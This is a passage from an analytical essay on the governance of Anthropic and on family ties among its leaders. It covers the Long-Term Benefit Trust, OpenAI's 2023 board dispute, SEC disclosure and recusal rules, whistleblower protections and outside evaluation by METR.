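The trustees cannot stop a release themselves either. If a director ignores their advice, their main remedy is to replace that director. Suppose they learn on Monday that Anthropic will release a dangerous model on Thursday. They could warn the four directors they elect, who could order a delay that afternoon. If those directors disagreed, the trustees would have three days to find replacements willing to join the board in the middle of a crisis.

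Some of the rules remain hard to check. In early October, loops noted that neither the Trust's founding agreement nor a voting agreement involving the Trust had been published. The voting agreement might require the Trust to choose certain kinds of directors, which would leave the trustees less free than they appear. Bilanz also complained about undisclosed terms later that month. The final prospectus has since described how the Trust appoints its members, but a summary can omit exceptions, which may matter most in a dispute.

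### The dispute over the Trust

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets out Anthropic's argument for the arrangement. Shareholders normally elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. This does little harm when the other people affected, such as customers and suppliers, can bargain for themselves. But the public has no contract with an AI lab and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic therefore has the Trust, rather than shareholders, elect most of its directors.

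The company expected the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme events and not to interfere in ordinary business. For example, they would make sure that leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The company also called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer the arrangement as a model for others.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything that shareholders opposed. It had defended the shareholders' power as a failsafe, because few people get such a design right the first time, and said that the majority needed to use it would rise as the Trust gained power.

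The critics' doubts carry less weight now that the Trust has elected directors, but it has not yet used its power in a known dispute with the founders. Since the listing, the Trust risks being overruled by the founders and employees instead of outside investors.

A failsafe is still reasonable in principle, because trustees could become careless or pursue a private cause, and the public could not vote them out. If an override took effect only after a long delay, and both sides published their reasons, Anthropic could correct a bad Trust without making it easy to rescue a friend.

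### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more legal power than most, but it still lost its dispute with the chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, and its six directors answered to no shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned.

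Three of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company and owned no shares in it. Ilya Sutskever, the fourth, was its chief scientist. None of Altman's relatives sat on the board or ran the company, so family loyalty cannot explain what followed.

The directors gave almost no details of what Altman had done. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Fortune. Sutskever himself signed it, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive. Within five days, Altman had agreed to return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

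Employees had reasons besides loyalty to revolt. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Others were probably angry that the board would not explain itself. Nobody knows how many would have left.

The reasons for the dismissal are also disputed. Fortune describes safety concerns as a factor, but a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust had driven the decision, not worries about product safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority but had not foreseen how much disruption they would cause.

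The case is weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous product, but stronger evidence about what happens after independent directors use their power. Most of the research on independence is meant to predict whether directors will dismiss a chief executive. These directors were willing to dismiss a famous one, but they could not make the decision last.

Anthropic's directors could face similar pressure, even though Amazon and Google have no votes on general matters. Microsoft had influence over OpenAI without a board seat because it could offer the staff jobs and the computing power they needed. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over some of its financing, but adds that this does not show that any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

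Kinship would make it harder to replace a dismissed chief executive. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario, the obvious immediate successor would be his sister, who already manages Anthropic's daily operations. If she refused, or tried to get him reinstated, the directors would have to find someone else while much of the executive team waited to see which side would win. If she had helped to hide the conduct that led to his dismissal, they would need to replace both siblings at once.

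But Daniela could also make a dismissal succeed. If she told the staff that her brother had broken a safety rule and had to go, few would suspect her of doing it for her own advancement, a reassurance an outsider could not offer. Directors who need to act against one sibling should therefore find out early whether the other agrees, if they can do so without giving the first a chance to prepare.

### What directors need besides votes

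More independence is of little help to directors who are already willing to act but badly informed. To stop a leader, directors have to hear about the problem, be willing to act and make their decision last. Suppose the chances of these are 30%, 80% and 50%, which are invented numbers. The directors then succeed 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5). Perfectly independent directors, who are always willing to act, would raise that only to 15%, while doubling the chance that directors hear about the problem would raise it to 24%.

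A lab could inform its outside directors much as many large drug trials inform an independent committee. The committee sees interim results that the company's own managers do not, and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are coming to harm. Narasimhan would know this system well. A lab could send the results of its most important safety tests to directors and management at the same time. A chief executive could then no longer decide whether to tell the directors about a failed test his sister was responsible for, though directors without technical training would need their own advisers to interpret the results.

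Directors also need measures short of dismissal. If they can only fire the chief executive, they will tend to wait for a disaster, and by then the model may already have been released. Ordering a two-week delay, a second set of tests or a different manager for one project is less humiliating for everyone, including relatives, and few engineers would resign over such a delay.

If directors have to dismiss someone, they need a successor who has already agreed to serve and a clear explanation they can publish the same day. OpenAI's board had neither a successor whose support it could count on nor an explanation that satisfied the staff. The explanation would be harder to write if the evidence involved security secrets or a colleague's marriage, so the directors should have their own lawyers to help decide what they can reveal.

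A chief executive can help by promising publicly not to rally the staff if the board removes him. The promise would not be enforceable, but employees who had heard it would find it harder to see a revolt as loyal. At a lab led by siblings, both would need to make it, because otherwise one could rally the staff on the other's behalf.

Giving directors all this makes them harder to resist when they are wrong. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021, the brand announced it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that the board could do as it liked regardless of the damage to Unilever, and called the arrangement "ill-considered". The board kept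 its legal authority over the mission, but Unilever still controlled the business and got around the board the next year by selling its Israeli ice-cream operation to a local company.

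## Disclosure, recusal and outside checks

Directors can deal with a family tie only if they know about it. American law requires listed companies to disclose some family ties, and people with a conflict can recuse themselves from the decision. Disclosure and recusal were designed mainly for conflicts over money, and they work less well when a relative influences safety policy.

### What American rules reveal about relatives

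Two parts of Regulation S-K, the federal rules on what companies must tell investors, deal with relatives. Item 401(d) covers family ties among directors and executive officers (Deloitte, *Subpart 229.400*). Item 404 covers transactions between the company and its leaders' relatives (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*). Nasdaq has a separate family test for director independence.

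| Rule | Who counts as a relative | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item 401(d) | Anyone related by blood, marriage or adoption, as far as first cousins | The company must state any tie among its directors and executive officers |
| Item 404(a) | Spouses, parents, children, siblings, step-parents, stepchildren, in-laws and people who share the household | The company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a leader's relative has a material interest |
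| Nasdaq's independence test | Spouses, parents, children, siblings, in-laws and people who share the home | A director is not independent if a relative has been an executive officer of the company in the past three years |

Item 401(d) covers Dario and Daniela Amodei, but covers Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, only if he is an executive officer. A company filing for the first time must also identify "significant employees", such as important research scientists, but does not have to disclose their family relationships.

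Karnofsky's pay comes under Item 404 because he is married to one director and the brother-in-law of another. Posner points out in *New interps under Item 404, related-person transactions* that the $120,000 threshold applies to all compensation, not just salary. A company going public must report on its last three fiscal years and the current one, a period that includes all of Karnofsky's time at Anthropic. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has enforced the rule, charging the payments company Shift4 with failing to disclose payments to its leaders' relatives.

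Under SEC guidance, companies must also describe how they review such transactions, even if they have none to report. Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to do the review, and controlled companies such as Anthropic are not exempt.

The rules have gaps. Item 404 does not cover cousins, and it generally excludes a family's interest in a supplier if the leaders and their relatives together own less than 10%. A director whose brother earned $5 million a year as a researcher at the lab could pass Nasdaq's specific tests, as long as the brother was not an executive officer. The board would then have to decide whether the tie was likely to affect the director's judgment.

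A more serious problem for a safety mission is that Item 404 bases disclosure on the amount of money involved, regardless of the relative's influence over safety. A lab would have to disclose paying its chief executive's sister $130,000 to run the cafeteria, but not paying her $110,000 to write the rules for releasing dangerous models. It also would not have to disclose that an unpaid relative had shaped those rules in private conversation.

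### Holden Karnofsky and the responsible scaling policy

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that Karnofsky led, gave OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years, and he joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its web page about the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually frank and let readers judge the grant for themselves, but they had no say in whether Open Philanthropy made it.

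Karnofsky and Daniela later married. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he argued that AI companies should commit in advance to adopting particular safeguards if their models gain particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is based on the same idea.

Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman reported the hire the following month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He worked on the policy under Jared Kaplan, who had become the executive responsible for it a few months earlier.

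In February 2026, Anthropic published a major revision of the policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell short of what a model's abilities required. The new version dropped the strict form of that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also required regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Critics considered the change a broken promise. Kaplan argued that stopping alone would help no one if competitors continued. Karnofsky, who had worked on the revision, defended it in a personal essay.

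Under the previous version's rules, Dario and Kaplan had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky's brother-in-law, Dario, and his manager, Kaplan, were therefore responsible for proposing a policy he had worked on, and his wife sat on the board that approved it. It is unclear whether she voted, but most directors were from outside the family.

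None of this is evidence that the marriage changed the policy. Competition, commercial pressure or an honest conclusion that the old promise was unworkable could explain the revision equally well. Karnofsky's household would gain if a looser policy raised the share price, but so would Kaplan, who holds about as much stock as Daniela and has no family tie. The narrower concern about kinship is that an employee who thinks the policy is too weak has to criticise the work of the president's husband, and that the colleagues who could overrule him may hesitate to do so.

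Anthropic answers that he reports to Kaplan, which addresses who sets his pay and assesses his work, but not that hesitation. His expertise is the better defence, because few people had comparable experience of funding AI safety, overseeing a lab and writing about this type of policy. A lab that refused to hire employees' spouses would have gone without it. He may also find it easier than most employees to tell Anthropic's president that a release breaks the rules.

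Investors can learn only part of this from the prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's October filing lists the siblings' posts but not their relationship, which Item 401(d) requires the company to disclose elsewhere. The ownership figures include Karnofsky's small holding, but the disclosure rules would not require the company to explain which parts of the safety policy he wrote or who disagreed with him.

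### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest should help people allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance, after receiving suggestions from advisers who had looked at the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses knew this.

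| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Guessers took about $3 off the advice when they did not know about the conflict and about $6 off when they did. But advisers whose conflict was disclosed had raised their suggestions by another $4, so the guesses still went up and the guessers earned less. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, and that others may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

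Disclosure can also make it awkward to reject advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after learning of a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow their advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. Suppose Daniela told the board, "Holden is my husband, but I think his policy is right." A director who then objected might seem to be calling her biased.

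Later work is more favourable to disclosure. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers were more likely to avoid a conflict, when they could, if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Also, unlike students who advise a stranger about coins, Anthropic's leaders work with the same directors for years, so exaggeration could damage their reputation.

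These findings suggest that disclosure helps most before a conflict exists. A chief executive who knows he will have to explain hiring his brother-in-law may choose another candidate or have someone else choose. When Daniela speaks at a board meeting, every director already knows who her husband is, so repeating it doesn't help them decide how much to discount her opinion.

### Leaving the room

Recusal works well for a narrow decision. If the board has to approve Karnofsky's pay, Dario and Daniela can leave the room while the other directors compare his pay with that of similar researchers. Recusal works badly if the conflicted person has already shaped the choice, as Elon Musk had before he recused himself from Tesla's final board vote on SolarCity.

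A chief executive also has influence over whoever decides in his place. The next table applies the earlier formula, p × H > a × L + c, to a warning about the chief executive's sister, again with a harm (H) of 1,000 and a loss to her (L) of 25.

| Who decides | Weight on her loss (a) | Own cost of acting (c) | Chance of harm needed for action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her brother, the chief executive | 0.7 | 5 | 2.25% |
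| A manager who works for him | 0 | 30 | 3% |
| An outside director he cannot remove | 0 | 5 | 0.5% |

Handing the decision to a subordinate makes matters worse in this example. The manager feels no affection for the sister but still works for her brother. Recusal helps only if the decision goes to someone who doesn't depend on the person who is recused.

The responsible scaling policy raises a different problem, because it applies to every powerful model Anthropic trains. If Dario and Daniela recused themselves from everything Karnofsky's work affected, the company's two most senior executives would have no say in its most important safety decisions. They could hardly do their jobs, and the directors would lose the pair's knowledge of the models and the staff.

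When the main American heart associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with a relevant financial tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A lab could let relatives give evidence on the same terms. That would keep their knowledge available, though a persuasive chief executive could still sway the others before they voted.

### Why employees may keep quiet

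Outside directors who take over a decision still need staff to tell them what is wrong. Verbeke and Kano (2012), in *The Transaction Cost Economics Theory of the Family Firm*, argued that family firms tend toward "bifurcation bias", treating relatives as loyal and valuable by default and other employees as replaceable and self-interested. For example, the boss assumes that a relative who misses a deadline was overworked, but that an unrelated engineer who misses one was careless.

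A company could show altruism bias toward relatives and still treat everyone else fairly. Bifurcation bias also involves misjudging people outside the family, so their warnings get less weight. Verbeke and Kano proposed it as a theory and did not measure it. At Anthropic, the division might be between the founders and everyone else, since most of Dario's inner circle is unrelated to him.

Employees often keep concerns from their bosses even when no family is involved. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship. If the boss has a relative at the company, speaking up could damage the employee's relationship with both of them.

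How much this matters depends on how many people know about the problem. Suppose five engineers notice a skipped test, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 83%. If the person responsible is the chief executive's sister and each engineer's chance falls to 15%, the chance of at least one report falls to 56%. If only one engineer knows, it falls from 30% to 15%. Relatives therefore put reporting most at risk in small, secretive projects, which are common at AI labs.

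### Reporting a danger at Anthropic

Earlier versions of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and required a way for staff to take complaints about that executive to one or more directors. While Kaplan held that role and managed Karnofsky, a complaint about Karnofsky's work would have gone to his manager. A complaint about Kaplan could have gone to Karnofsky's wife, who was one of the directors.

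California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers from punishment for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised test should be protected.

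The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a product designer who overheard something would have to rely on more general laws. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list, and Anthropic's trustees do not appear to be either. A complaint that the chief executive favours his sister would not qualify unless it also concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

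Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with their officers and directors quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but this exception doesn't cover the person's relatives. If an engineer accused Dario of hiding a failed test, the company could keep the report from him but would still have to share it with Daniela. She might insist on an investigation, or she might warn him, and if the engineer worked in a team of four, he could probably guess who had complained.

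Anthropic's listing gave its employees further protection, because federal law bars retaliation against employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. Reporting a false statement about safety in the prospectus could qualify. But these laws are better at compensating people after retaliation than at encouraging them to speak, because an engineer who wins a lawsuit may still have lost their job and their friends at work.

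### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outsiders with access to a lab can look for problems without waiting for an employee to report them. In September 2026, Dario proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab was following its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. The following month, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, had such access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

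METR had already used private material to review Anthropic's work. METR (2026) examined the argument in the company's February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because the models had reached the top of most relevant tests. A survey of 16 people about their employer's product is weak evidence, and an outside reviewer is well placed to point that out.

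The October 2026 review was more critical. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

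METR published that review five days after Anthropic announced the new access, which counts against the idea that METR would say only what the company wanted. But the review covered models and safeguards, not whether the founders treat relatives differently. Evaluators with an employee's access might find a skipped test or an ignored warning, but they would be less likely to learn that a brother and sister had made the decision in a private conversation.

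METR's independence is also open to question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Some of the connections involve Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the research centre from which METR was spun out, and METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved. Although the ties are well documented, the accusation that Anthropic chose METR to sabotage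 oversight is not, and METR's October review fits it poorly.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes similar overlaps in staff and funding across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses an invented example to show weaknesses in the forum's 19-page independence standard. In it, a brother gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation group with their father's money, and accepts a lucrative job from her while assessing her company. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the standard's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

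While METR was assessing Anthropic before its listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks but accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about working for both organisations at once. Bak-Coleman points out that a leading scientific journal asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. A possible future salary may matter more to an evaluator or a trustee than a past one.

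METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for strong working relationships with labs affected some of METR's decisions, including which redactions it challenged. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. Readers cannot judge these omissions, although METR stands by what it published.

Anthropic compared the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. No law requires Anthropic to admit METR, and Gyges argues that the company could revoke METR's access at any time. The public might take revocation after a harsh report as a warning, but only if METR were free to announce it. For its risk report earlier in 2026, METR offered the participating companies a "silent exit", which apparently let them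 withdraw without outsiders finding out.
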